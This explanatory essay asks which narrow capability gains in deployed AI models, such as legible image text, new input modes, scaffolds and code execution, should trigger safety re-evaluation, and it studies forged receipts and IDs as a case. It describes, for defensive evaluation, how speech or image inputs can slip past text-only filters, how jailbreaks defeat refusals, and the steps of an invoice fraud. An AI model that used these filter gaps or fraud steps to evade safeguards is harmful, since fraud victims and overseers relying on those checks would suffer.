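# Which narrow capability gains should trigger re-evaluation of an already deployed model

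## Why a released model may need testing again

Re-evaluation means testing a released model again for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards or both. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their most capable models before release and publish much of what they find in documents called system cards. The results apply only to the version and setup tested. After release, the company may train the model further, connect it to new tools, let it work for longer or put it in a new app. Most of these changes probably add no danger worth measuring, but some invalidate the company's reason for judging the release acceptable. Full testing is too slow to repeat after every change, so developers and anyone who oversees them have to decide how much testing each change justifies.

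The change that prompts retesting is often small. A narrow capability gain is an improvement in one skill rather than in general ability. For example, image generators that used to produce garbled lettering can now put readable text into a picture. Voice cloning lets a model imitate a particular person's voice from a recording. Code execution lets a model run the programs it writes, see the errors and try again. A longer context window (the amount of text or other input a model can take into account at once) lets it work across a whole archive of documents or a very long conversation.

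### What developers test before release

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of practice from the large developers' industry body, describes three types of test. A relative capability assessment compares the new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model the developer has already judged safe enough. If the new model does consistently worse, the developer can usually stop testing. A bottleneck assessment covers the step that most limits success in a harm pathway, which is the sequence of steps by which someone could use the model to cause a given harm. If experts believe that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill keeps novices from making biological weapons, testers check whether the model can coach a novice through laboratory procedures. A threat simulation covers a long stretch of the pathway at once. Novices attempt a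 safe stand-in for the real task, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare how far each group gets.

All of these are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when testers draw out its full ability (known as elicitation). They are easily confused with safeguard evaluations, which measure whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the most capable model the company had then released widely, gives an example. Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about the unwritten know-how and troubleshooting that biological weapons work would need, well under the expert baseline of 80%. But it had declined to answer many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The true figure lies between the two. A developer who took the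 63% at face value would have mistaken refusal for ignorance, and the first user with a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) would have exposed the mistake. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, tested Astra's capabilities with the production filters off and included a "helpful-only" version of the model.

### Inability and safeguards

In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments AI developers can make into four categories. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) builds on two of them for misuse: the model is unable to do the harm, or safeguards stop it.

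In outline, an inability argument starts with a red team, people who play the attacker, listing the ways in which users or the model itself could cause unacceptable harm. The developer turns these into proxy tasks, trains the model to bring out whatever ability it has, and shows that it still fails. The argument also rests on two premises. The first is that the red team is about as good as real users at thinking up attacks, which Clymer and colleagues concede is difficult to justify. The second is that the model will stay incapable throughout deployment, even as it learns or people modify it. This second premise is a risk assumption, a stated reason for accepting a risk that a later change could make false. It may well have been true when the model was tested, but the test can't ensure that it stays true.

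A safety argument based on safeguards accepts that the model has the dangerous ability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) presents such an argument for a hypothetical large-scale harm, claiming that the model with its safeguards does not raise the risk above a set threshold. The example also allows the developer one month to notice a problem and respond before the risk crosses that threshold, a figure it describes as arbitrary. New capabilities can still weaken this kind of argument. A text filter may miss the same request when it is spoken, and a one-month response window offers less protection if the model can now do in a day what used to take an attacker weeks.

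The case for releasing GPT-6 Astra relies on safeguards for some risks and on the model's inability to cause harm for others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, and bars the release of a High model until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The case for release therefore depends entirely on safeguards in that area. In AI self-improvement, it depends on inability, because the model stayed below High. In biology, it depends on both. OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known threats, and relies on safeguards for that, but judges that it falls short of Critical, the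 level at which a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. Astra scored below the provisional threshold on all four tests for the Critical level. On one of them, which involves predicting whether variants of a viral shell will package successfully, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. A narrow gain in protein design could close a gap like that, while a gain in an unrelated skill such as drawing legible street signs could not, though it might affect other risks.

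*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on the argument that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and that this was unlikely to last. In cybersecurity and biology, it lasted less than two years. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) lists all three models in the family as High in both fields, including Luna, the cheapest.

Older industries also have to revise their safety cases, though less often. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the argument for an aircraft control system stays largely the same until the next design change or certification cycle. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and further training or new software around the model changes the risk again. A firm that builds on another company's model may receive an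 update it didn't request. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that work on safety cases for frontier AI borrowed the term from other industries but rarely treats the case as something to maintain throughout a system's life.

### What users actually meet

Training produces weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Users always use these weights as part of a larger product. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) divide a deployed product into a model layer, a system layer and a surface layer. They observe that current rules apply mainly to the model, while many changes happen outside it.

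The model layer changes when the developer alters the weights, for instance through more post-training, which follows the first large training run and shapes the model's skills and behavior. Post-training on chemistry problems can make the model better at chemistry in general, including skills the developer did not want it to gain. Developers also compress weights to make a model cheaper to run, but this is more likely to remove a skill than to add one.

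The system layer consists of what the developer adds around the weights. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes each conversation, can tell the model to plan before it acts. Tools let the model do things it cannot do with text alone, such as search the web or send an email. Filters block some of the model's skills, so loosening a filter gives users access to a skill the model already had. OpenAI deliberately loosens filters for approved security defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue, under which Astra's completion rate for finding, analysing and patching software flaws rose to 100% in the company's tests. Routing determines which of several models answers a request, so a new routing rule can give the user a stronger model.

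A change in inference compute, the computation a model uses to produce an answer, can also be a reason to retest. It is easy to overlook because nothing visible changes. On SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser software, GPT-5.6 Sol and the later GPT-6 Sol did about equally well when they produced similar amounts of output. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score was 79.1%, against 66.3% for GPT-6 Sol, but it used more output to reach that score.

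The surface is where users reach the model, such as a chat window, a phone app, or an API for programmers. The same model can behave differently on each. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure filters content by default on OpenAI models, while OpenAI's own API does not. A new surface can also add a skill by giving the model a new kind of input, such as sound from a microphone or messages from the user's inbox.

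### Four ways a skill can arrive

A developer may replace a model's weights but keep its name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months, and programmers who had built on that name got each new version automatically. Some developers make changes without announcing them. Not every change adds capability. *GardenBench* (2026), a small test that researchers ran daily, recorded a slight dip in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on 26 and 27 July 2026, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing suggests a link but does not prove one.

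A new feature is easier to spot when the model's weights stay the same. Suppose a developer accepted a model's risk partly because the model could not check whether its own programs worked, and then connected a tool that runs code. The model can now run its programs to check them, so the developer's assumption is false even though the weights have not changed since the model passed its tests.

New combinations of existing features are harder to judge because no single feature looks new. In late September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, follows up across email, text message and Slack, and often delegates work to other agents. According to OpenAI, persistence and teams of agents already existed, and the new feature was a time budget that guides how long a dot works. But a dot can do jobs that the same model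 cannot do in a chat window.

Outsiders can also improve a released model's performance without any change by the developer. They do this with a better scaffold, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and work in many steps. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on it when the researcher Nicholas Carlini replaced the Princeton team's scaffold with one that used Claude Code, and the team declared the benchmark solved. Some of the improvement came from correcting grading errors. Claude Code is also Anthropic's own product, so the case is better evidence that scaffolds affect performance than that outsiders can improve a model on their own.

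*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports contrary evidence. It tested two models on 50 programming tasks in three open-source scaffolds, and each model's pass rate differed by no more than 8 percentage points between scaffolds. Chance could explain all but the largest gap. The number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) used per solved task varied far more, by as much as fortyfold. The two findings may be compatible if switching between decent scaffolds changes little but replacing a poorly suited one changes a lot. However, a developer does not know which kind it used in its own tests. OpenAI calls its capability results a "lower bound" for this kind of reason.

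### Why not test everything after every change

Time is the main obstacle. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons with an older model take days. A bottleneck assessment for a model near a worrying threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something odd turns up. Threat simulations are "extremely resource intensive", and the Forum doubts that developers could run them for every model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects similar complaints about trials with human participants: participants are hard to recruit, tasks are hard to make realistic, and small groups may miss a real effect.

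Outside testers also need time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. With much less time, testers tend to find only the obvious weaknesses. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026, added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and added dots on 29 September. An outside team that began its 20 business days on Astra's launch day would still have been testing it when dots came out. A small automated test can run every day, as GardenBench did, but a change in a general score is little evidence of whether a novice could now culture a pathogen.

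Two papers give plausible but conflicting advice about how much to retest after an update. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating the complete configuration that users will get, because memory, tool policies and workflows can alter behaviour even when the weights stay fixed. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) holds that an update reopens only the parts of an evaluation whose conditions or assumptions it changes. Task definitions and scoring rules can carry over, but claims about the model's output need fresh evidence if the tested build has changed materially. The second approach seems the only practical one, but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever decides what an update has affected.

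OpenAI's September releases show a developer deciding what to re-test. OpenAI skipped the tests for Critical biological ability on GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. For dots, it re-tested alignment (whether the model acts as its users and developers intend), resistance to malicious instructions hidden in emails, and the misuse filters, which blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity in dots, compared with 85% in the existing coding product. It used Astra, the last version with a full safety assessment, as the baseline and carried over its capability results. This matters little for cybersecurity, because Astra was already at the top level and a higher score could not have changed that. It is riskier for biology, where OpenAI still relied on Astra being unable to do the most harmful things. OpenAI warns in its own system card that longer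 runs or different scaffolding, both of which dots have, could bring out more ability than the tests had found.

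## How a gain in one skill opens a way to do harm

A developer that applies old test results to a changed product assumes that the change has not affected what made the harm difficult. Checking that assumption requires knowing what the difficulty was. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, describes capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. A better score leads to harm only through particular people, targets and circumstances, so the analysis has to start from the harm and work back to the skill.

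### Writing down the pathway

Invoice fraud is a harm pathway with five steps. A criminal has to find a company and learn who pays its bills, work out which suppliers it uses, produce a convincing invoice from one of them with new bank details, answer the accounts clerk's emailed questions, and move the money before anyone notices. A model that writes well helps with most of these steps, but it is little use for producing the invoice if the text in its images is garbled.

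Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* how Google DeepMind tests whether a model helps cyberattackers. They derived seven typical attack chains from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks. They then identified the bottlenecks in each chain and chose tests that measure how much a model cuts the attacker's costs at those stages.

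Finding the bottleneck is the hard part, and Rodriguez and colleagues admit that it is subjective. They studied records of real break-ins, with timelines of what the attackers did. They also showed experts past cases and asked how much time, effort and knowledge each phase had taken relative to the rest. A step can hold attackers back by being slow or expensive even if it nearly always works in the end. The researchers also found that tests in early 2025 concentrated on exploiting software flaws. These tests often skipped other phases in which models showed promise, such as scouting a target and avoiding detection, so they could miss a narrow gain there.

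The developer can then write down a risk assumption for each step that the model fails. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* recommends starting from a sentence that observations could contradict. "The model has limited image skills" is too vague to meet that standard, but someone could later show that "Fewer than one in ten of its invoices would get past an accounts clerk" has become false.

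### How much one step matters

If every step has to succeed, the chance that the whole attempt succeeds is the product of the chances for each step. If four of the five steps in the fraud succeed 90% of the time and the invoice succeeds 10% of the time, the whole fraud works 6.6% of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.1).

An update that raises the invoice step's success rate from 10% to 90% brings the fraud's overall success rate to 59%, while one that raises a strong step from 90% to 99% brings it to only 7.2%. Yet the second update looks slightly more impressive by the usual measure of progress, the reduction in failures, because it cuts that step's failures tenfold and the first cuts them ninefold. Even if all four strong steps became perfect, the fraud would work just 10% of the time, because the invoice step would still fail 90% of the time. So a developer can't rank gains by how much a benchmark score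 moved.

Some pathways to harm are hard because many steps all have to go right, rather than because the model is weak at one of them. In a 20-step task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole task 12% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the task 54% of the time. In general, a model that gets each of r steps right with probability q succeeds with probability q to the power r. Zhao and Ren (2026) use this formula in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. If a test counts only complete successes, the score stays close to zero while the steps improve, and then climbs steeply.

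Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a task can get before the chance of a flawless run falls to one half. The length in steps is ln(0.5) divided by ln(p), where p is the reliability of each step. That gives about 7 steps at 90%, 23 at 97% and 69 at 99%. For long pathways, general reliability is therefore the capability to watch, and a gain of a few points on a test of short tasks may be reason enough to rerun the tests of long ones.

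### Where the arithmetic misleads

The multiplication is exact only if each figure is the chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. Testers rarely have that figure, because they usually test each step from a clean start, and models behave differently in the middle of a long job. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best of them had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted errors in a model's earlier answers, its later answers got worse, unless the model reasoned before answering.

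Multiplying the step scores can also give a success rate that is much too low. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of multiplication for cyberattacks, and one of its calculations gives 0.084 where end-to-end evidence suggests 0.60. Separate step scores don't account for a model's ability to recover from a mistake or try another route during a whole attack.

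If a criminal can make 20 independent attempts at the 10% step, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The fraud as a whole then succeeds 58% of the time, almost as often as if the step's success rate had risen to 90%. But as Zhao and Ren point out for AI-generated answers in general, having a correct answer among the candidates helps only if you can pick it out. A forger can look at 20 invoices and choose the best, but someone who has to send all 20 to the same clerk can't.

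Models also tend to improve at several steps together. Jackson and colleagues give the example that a model good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. A gain that the developer considers narrow may therefore make the model better at several steps. Developers can model the links between steps, but five steps have ten pairs to estimate and ten steps have forty-five, which is a good reason to keep pathways short.

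Finally, the attacker may already have another tool for the weak step. Anterola and colleagues account for this with an either-or formula. If two routes succeed with chances a and b, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). For example, anyone with a word processor can fake an invoice. Suppose this works 80% of the time. With the old model as a second option, the fraud succeeds 54% of the time, and with the improved model 64%. This increase is much smaller than the one from 6.6% to 59% calculated for the model alone.

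The arithmetic is therefore better for ranking steps than for predicting harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine detailed models of this kind with help from cybersecurity experts, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

### Four ways a gain matters

Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. Murray and colleagues split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. Across their nine models, no single factor accounted for most of the added risk. A narrow gain can raise expected harm by increasing any of these factors, and four routes seem to cover most cases.

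The first way a gain in one skill can enable harm is by removing a bottleneck. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes in its definition of High capability in cybersecurity a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".

A gain can also move harmful content into a form that existing filters do not check. Getting past the developer's filter is also a step in the pathway. If the filter blocks nine in ten harmful requests, each request has a 10% chance of getting through. If the model gains the ability to take the same requests as speech, and the filter checks only text, that chance may rise to nearly 100%. The model has no new dangerous knowledge, so a capability evaluation would find no change, and only a safeguard evaluation would detect the problem.

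Rodriguez and colleagues think the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is that it makes expensive stages cheap. Finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, which limits such attacks to people who can pay for that time. They suggest tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, the way statisticians track inflation, and updating the basket as attacks change. A fall in cost can do harm even if the success rate stays the same. A scam that works once in a hundred tries is a poor use of time if each try takes an hour, but at a minute per try it works about every hour and forty minutes.

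Lastly, a gain can combine with a skill that was harmless alone. Murray and colleagues criticise the usual practice of measuring each capability in isolation because it misses such combinations. Suppose the fraud has two weak steps that each succeed 10% of the time and three strong ones that each succeed 90% of the time. The whole fraud succeeds 0.7% of the time. Raising one weak step to 90% increases that to 6.6%, which a reviewer might reasonably approve. Raising the other, perhaps a year later and in a different product, increases it to 59%. The first approval was valid only while the second step stayed weak. This is also a reason to compare each update with the fully assessed baseline and not just with the previous version.

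### A screening test

These four routes give four questions to ask about any gain:

1. Does it improve a step that currently holds back a harm pathway?
2. Does it let harmful content go in or come out in a form that the filters do not read?
3. Does it cut the cost or skill needed by enough that more people could do the harm, or the same people could do it more often?
4. Does it complete a pathway when combined with the skills and tools the model already has?

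One "yes" justifies testing, but only of the pathway concerned. If nobody can answer a question about a severe harm, the developer should treat the answer as "yes", because being wrong would be far worse than spending a few days on testing. For minor harms, a quick check is probably enough.

Suppose an update lets a model judge photographs of laboratory work, so that a user can send a picture of a failed culture and ask what went wrong. If a lack of hands-on skill is what stops novices from making biological weapons, the update could help them get past that barrier. The risk is greater if the model already knows the relevant procedures, and to the extent that it replaces an experienced colleague who would check the novice's work. A text filter would probably miss such a request, because the words "why did this fail?" are harmless without the photograph. The developer should repeat its test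 of whether the model can coach a novice, this time with photographs, and check whether the misuse filters work on requests that include pictures.

Now suppose that the model gets better at writing poetry. It is hard to name a severe harm that better poetry would make possible. Poems are text, so the existing filters can check them. A request disguised as a poem might get past the model's refusals, but that depends on how the model interprets verse, whereas this update changed how it writes verse. Better poetry does not make any attack noticeably easier, and no dangerous combination with other skills comes to mind. The developer can record these answers and leave the model in use without re-evaluating it.

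The questions apply to everything the developer did to the model, which may go beyond the advertised improvement. If the better poetry came from training on emotionally persuasive writing in general, the model may also have become better at manipulating people, which would change the answers.

### The risk-assumption register

The screening test works only if someone has kept a list of the assumptions the developer is relying on. This list, called a risk-assumption register, records each assumption, the evidence for it, the change that would make it false, and the person responsible for noticing that change. The third row below uses OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, and the rest is made up for illustration.

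| Assumption | Evidence | What would void it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one in ten of the model's invoices would fool a clerk | Test with accounts staff before release | A new image generator; users posting legible documents | Head of image products |
| The misuse filter reads everything users send | Filter tests on typed text | A new kind of input, such as speech or photographs | Head of safeguards |
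| The model cannot reliably predict which variants of a viral shell will package | A score of 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 | A gain in protein design; more inference compute | Head of biology testing |
| The model loses its way in attacks of more than 20 steps | End-to-end trials with the standard scaffold | Better reliability on short tasks; a new scaffold | Head of cyber testing |

Jackson and colleagues report a similar proposal from their workshop, with a confidence level added for each assumption. When news arrives, whoever maintains the register can see which assumptions it has probably overturned. An assumption about how much expertise an attack requires, or how well defenders would respond, can become false even if the model doesn't change. The workshop participants suggested watching threat intelligence, incident databases and logs of how attackers use the models.

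The register has an owner column because nobody will update a row that has no owner. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* treats it as a flaw in the safety argument when nobody can supply the evidence. The developer knows when the weights or filters have changed, while the firm that built a product on the model knows what its customers ask for and what happens to the answers. Neither can keep the whole register up to date alone, so the developer needs to tell the firm about changes, and the firm needs to report failures to the developer.

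The workshop did not settle how often to update models of risk, but participants generally agreed that changes in the evidence should prompt an update and that a fixed schedule alone is not enough. A schedule is too slow when things change quickly and wastes effort when nothing has happened. Jackson and colleagues list plausible prompts: a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a fresh test result, or a core assumption that no longer holds. The same reasoning applies to tests of AI models. But evidence prompts an update only if someone is looking at it, so the register should probably include both these prompts and a review date, in case an owner stops looking.

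The register also makes it practical to reassess only what an update affects. Lee and colleagues design safety cases in modules for this purpose. A developer can revise one module and still trace how it supports the overall claim that the system is safe. A new speech feature would require reassessing the second row of the table but not the third. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* adds that the amount of retesting should depend on the stakes and on how much the tester can find out about the change. If a supplier won't say what it changed, a firm that uses the model has little basis for skipping any row.

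This can go wrong in two ways. Skills improve together, so an update may affect a row nobody expected it to, and a quick automated check of every row is a sensible precaution. The register also covers only the harms somebody thought of. Jackson and colleagues warn that any set of scenarios may capture just a fraction of the possible ones, so the total is better read as a minimum.

### "They could get it elsewhere"

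Many people would object that a gain hardly matters if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) separates baseline risk, which exists without AI, from marginal risk, which AI adds. On this view, only marginal risk should count. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models whose weights anyone can download, agrees that a model adds very little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible.

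The objection that the capability is available elsewhere is largely right for the faked invoice. People could already fake one with a word processor, and a developer that ignored this would overrate the gain. But the existing tools may take much more effort. A skilled forger might need an afternoon to copy a supplier's invoice well. A model that does it in a minute from a typed request lets people who have never used an image editor do the same, and lets the forger make a couple of hundred invoices in the time one used to take. Each invoice is no more convincing than before, but expected harm rises because more people attempt the fraud and the total number of attempts goes up.

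The answer also depends on what the developer compares its model with. According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind bases its cyberattack threshold on the harm added relative to a world without generative AI, while OpenAI specifies no such comparison for its thresholds. If each company instead compares its model with the best rival model, each can excuse its own gain by pointing to the other's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls this the "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline keeps shifting and the absolute risk can rise unnoticed. Even if no single release looks alarming, ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% over the previous one raise it by 63% in total.

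Comparisons between a model and its alternatives also go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from early 2025. If such a model remains easy to jailbreak, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and people who train it further can weaken its protections. The framework concludes that a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm will follow, and calls for triggers that prompt a new evaluation. It also notes that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with the alternatives, so the claim that attackers could get the same help elsewhere is often a guess.

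A developer relying on the claim that another tool already offers the same help should enter it in the register like any other assumption, with the tool's name, its price and the skill it takes to use. If the tool's maker later raises the price or tightens its filters, the assumption no longer holds, and the developer's model becomes the easiest place to get the help even though the model hasn't changed.

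## Readable text, realistic image editing and voice cloning

Media skills are good cases for the four screening questions because each gain reached many people and was misused publicly, often within days. They also show two failures that are easy to confuse. Some developers had not prepared for what people would do with a model's new skill, while others let people use an old skill for something harmful. A capability evaluation can reveal a new skill, but it won't show that a company's rules are too loose.

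### Why garbled lettering kept forgers out

Early image generators could produce a convincing picture of a restaurant table, but the bill on it would be covered in shapes that only resembled letters. Text remained "a bit of an Achilles' heel", according to TechSpot, even after many models had stopped getting hands wrong. This made forged documents easier to spot, because one garbled word gives away a fake. Receipts, prescriptions and screenshots of bank transfers are mostly text, and identity papers carry a name, a number and a date that somebody will read.

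The defect worked as an unplanned safeguard. In some ways it was better than a planned one, because it cost nothing to run, it covered every kind of document, and no jailbreak could get round it. But customers saw it as a fault, and developers were trying to fix it. If a company switched off a fraud filter, somebody would presumably ask what was going to replace it. People are less likely to ask that when a company teaches its model to spell, because they see the change as an improvement.

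On 25 March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT an image generator built into its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's launch post *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) contrasted the "surreal, breathtaking scenes" of existing generators with the "workhorse imagery" they struggled to produce. Receipts are an example of workhorse imagery, and within four days people were posting fake ones on X. TechSpot reported that the fakes had near-perfect formatting, itemised lists and realistic logos, though some had oddly spaced text or sums that did not add up. It also noted that few people look closely at a receipt for a small amount, so a forgery did not have to be perfect.

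People soon used the tool to fake other documents. Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025) reported that its tests produced plausible receipts, job offers and advertisements for Bitcoin investments. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, filed Futurism's *OpenAI's New Image Generator Is Incredible for Creating Fraudulent Documents* (2025) under an incident that also covers fake prescriptions. Cyber Security News' *ChatGPT’s Image Generator Leveraged to Create Fake Passport* described how researchers made a convincing passport with little effort, a forgery that had previously required specialist software and skill.

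The most convincing forgeries combined the new lettering with another new feature, editing a picture the user uploads. Black Dot Research's *Can fake receipts be generated on ChatGPT and used for fraud?* (2025) found a widely shared receipt that ChatGPT had made from scratch unconvincing, because the words did not bend with the creases in the paper. It found a second example much more realistic, in which a user had asked ChatGPT to change the text on a photo of a real receipt. Neither feature would have been as useful to a forger alone, and the fourth screening question is meant to catch such combinations.

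Most of these reports show what journalists, researchers and curious users could make, and there is less evidence of real fraud. An article published by USENIX, an association for computing researchers, cites security reports that by April 2025 people were using ChatGPT to fabricate accident photos and receipts for insurance claims. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims, attributed about 14% of the fraudulent documents it saw that September to AI, compared with none a year earlier. AppZen profits from worry about fake receipts, and its figure is a share of the fakes it caught, so some forgers may just have switched from Photoshop. Still, it is hard to explain a rise from none to 14% unless the new tools were easier to use.

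### What OpenAI had tested

OpenAI had noticed the gain. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety document for the new generator, lists the ability to render text and instructional diagrams as a source of risk that earlier models did not pose, and warns about new combinations of abilities. But its examples are photographs altered to harm the people in them and diagrams that explain how to make weapons. OpenAI was thinking about what people could learn from text in a picture, whereas a forged receipt does harm when someone accepts it as proof.

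OpenAI based its tests on those concerns. Outside red-teamers tried to get the system to produce forbidden images, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. With every safeguard switched on, the system avoided breaking OpenAI's policies in 97.1% of cases, and in 93.2% on a separate set of prompts meant to resemble real use. The human-written tests included 1,266 examples of violent, abusive or hateful imagery, 364 of erotic content and 25 of instructions for illicit activities, but OpenAI reported no test of forged documents.

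A score like 97.1% depends on what the company forbids. OpenAI counted an image as unsafe if it violated OpenAI's own policies, so a perfect score would show only that the safeguards enforced those policies. If no policy specifically covers fake pharmacy receipts, a grader looking for violations has no particular reason to mark one as unsafe, even if it would be very useful to a fraudster.

OpenAI also noted that the launch required no new evaluations under its Preparedness Framework beyond those already run on GPT-4o. Omitting new evaluations for receipts was consistent with the framework, which covers only severe harms such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. The omission was harder to justify for weapons diagrams, which OpenAI itself had raised as a new risk. A developer that re-tests only for catastrophic harms needs another process to catch fraud and other ordinary crime.

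The system did have real safeguards. The chat model could refuse a request, classifiers could block it before the generator started, and a monitoring model checked the finished picture. Every image also carried C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, but this helps only if the person looking at a receipt checks it, and a screenshot normally removes it. When TechRadar asked about the forgeries for *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts*, OpenAI replied that it monitors the images people make and acts when it finds violations. This may deter repeat offenders, but it does little to help an accounts clerk who has already paid a claim based on a fake receipt.

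A suitable test would have cost little. Testers could have mixed real receipts with generated ones and asked people who approve expenses to sort them at their normal working speed. Repeating the exercise with DALL·E 3, OpenAI's previous image model, would have shown what the upgrade changed. Testers could also have included fakes that a person made in ordinary editing software, to see how much the new model added to what forgers could already do. To complete the safeguard evaluation, they could have counted how many forgery requests the filters stopped. The test would also have needed to include edits of real documents, because testing lettering and editing separately would have missed the worst case, in which a forger uses both.

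For forged documents, the evidence points to a gain in skill. People could already ask DALL·E for a receipt, but the result would have been useless. The cause is less clear for fake pictures of politicians. OpenAI had tried to stop its DALL·E models from depicting any public figure, but in March 2025 it began to allow adult public figures, subject to its other rules. Someone who made a fake photo of a senator that April benefited from both better photorealism and a looser policy.

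### Later image models

A year later, OpenAI tested for the danger it had named in 2025 but had not tested under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), the new generator could handle dense text and search the web while planning a picture. OpenAI asked it for images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins, and had a bioweapons expert check the results. In a limited number of cases, the expert judged them accurate enough to help. OpenAI therefore set the safeguards as if the model had High capability in biology, and wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images.

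OpenAI's results for Images 2.0 also show why one overall score can mislead. The company ran deliberately difficult prompts through two modes, an instant one and a "thinking" one that reasons before it draws. About 99% ended safely in each, but for different reasons:

| | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a forbidden image | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those images the filters caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
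| Attempts that ended safely overall | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The thinking mode made fewer forbidden images, and the filters missed a larger share of them. Perhaps those were borderline cases that would be hard for any filter to catch. But if a later update made the thinking mode more compliant with forbidden requests, the filters would have to catch more images in the mode where they had performed worse. Comparing only the bottom row would not reveal this risk.

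By September 2026, OpenAI had a routine for evaluating image upgrades. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* compares two new models with Images 2.0, category by category. To measure dangerous knowledge, OpenAI took tests written for language models and had the image models draw their reasoning and final answers in a picture. Neither model reached the High level in biology or cybersecurity. However, an image model may well have more knowledge than it can fit into a drawing, and OpenAI kept the biological safeguards in place as a precaution.

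Forged documents still had no separate category. Fraud would presumably fall under "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", where unsafe images got past the safeguards 2.86% of the time for one new model and 3.27% for the other, compared with 2.45% for Images 2.0. It was the only category in which both new models did worse than the old one. The differences were not statistically significant and may be due to chance. But OpenAI advertised the upgrade for better layout and more faithful editing, so a forgery test would be informative.

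Vinogradov (2026), a study from outside the companies, tested document forgery more directly. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* covers several families of publicly available models, including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Google's Nano Banana. The models reproduced the surface look of identity documents but not their structure or the details that forensic examiners look for. The paper concludes that the risk of forensic-quality fakes may be overestimated.

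That is good news for border control, but less so for anyone who accepts a photo of an ID by email. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, cites a press report of an Indian technology worker who made realistic-looking tax and identity cards with Nano Banana. Both findings can be true, because a forged document only has to pass the check applied to it. A developer that relies on Vinogradov's result should therefore write down which check the result is meant to cover.

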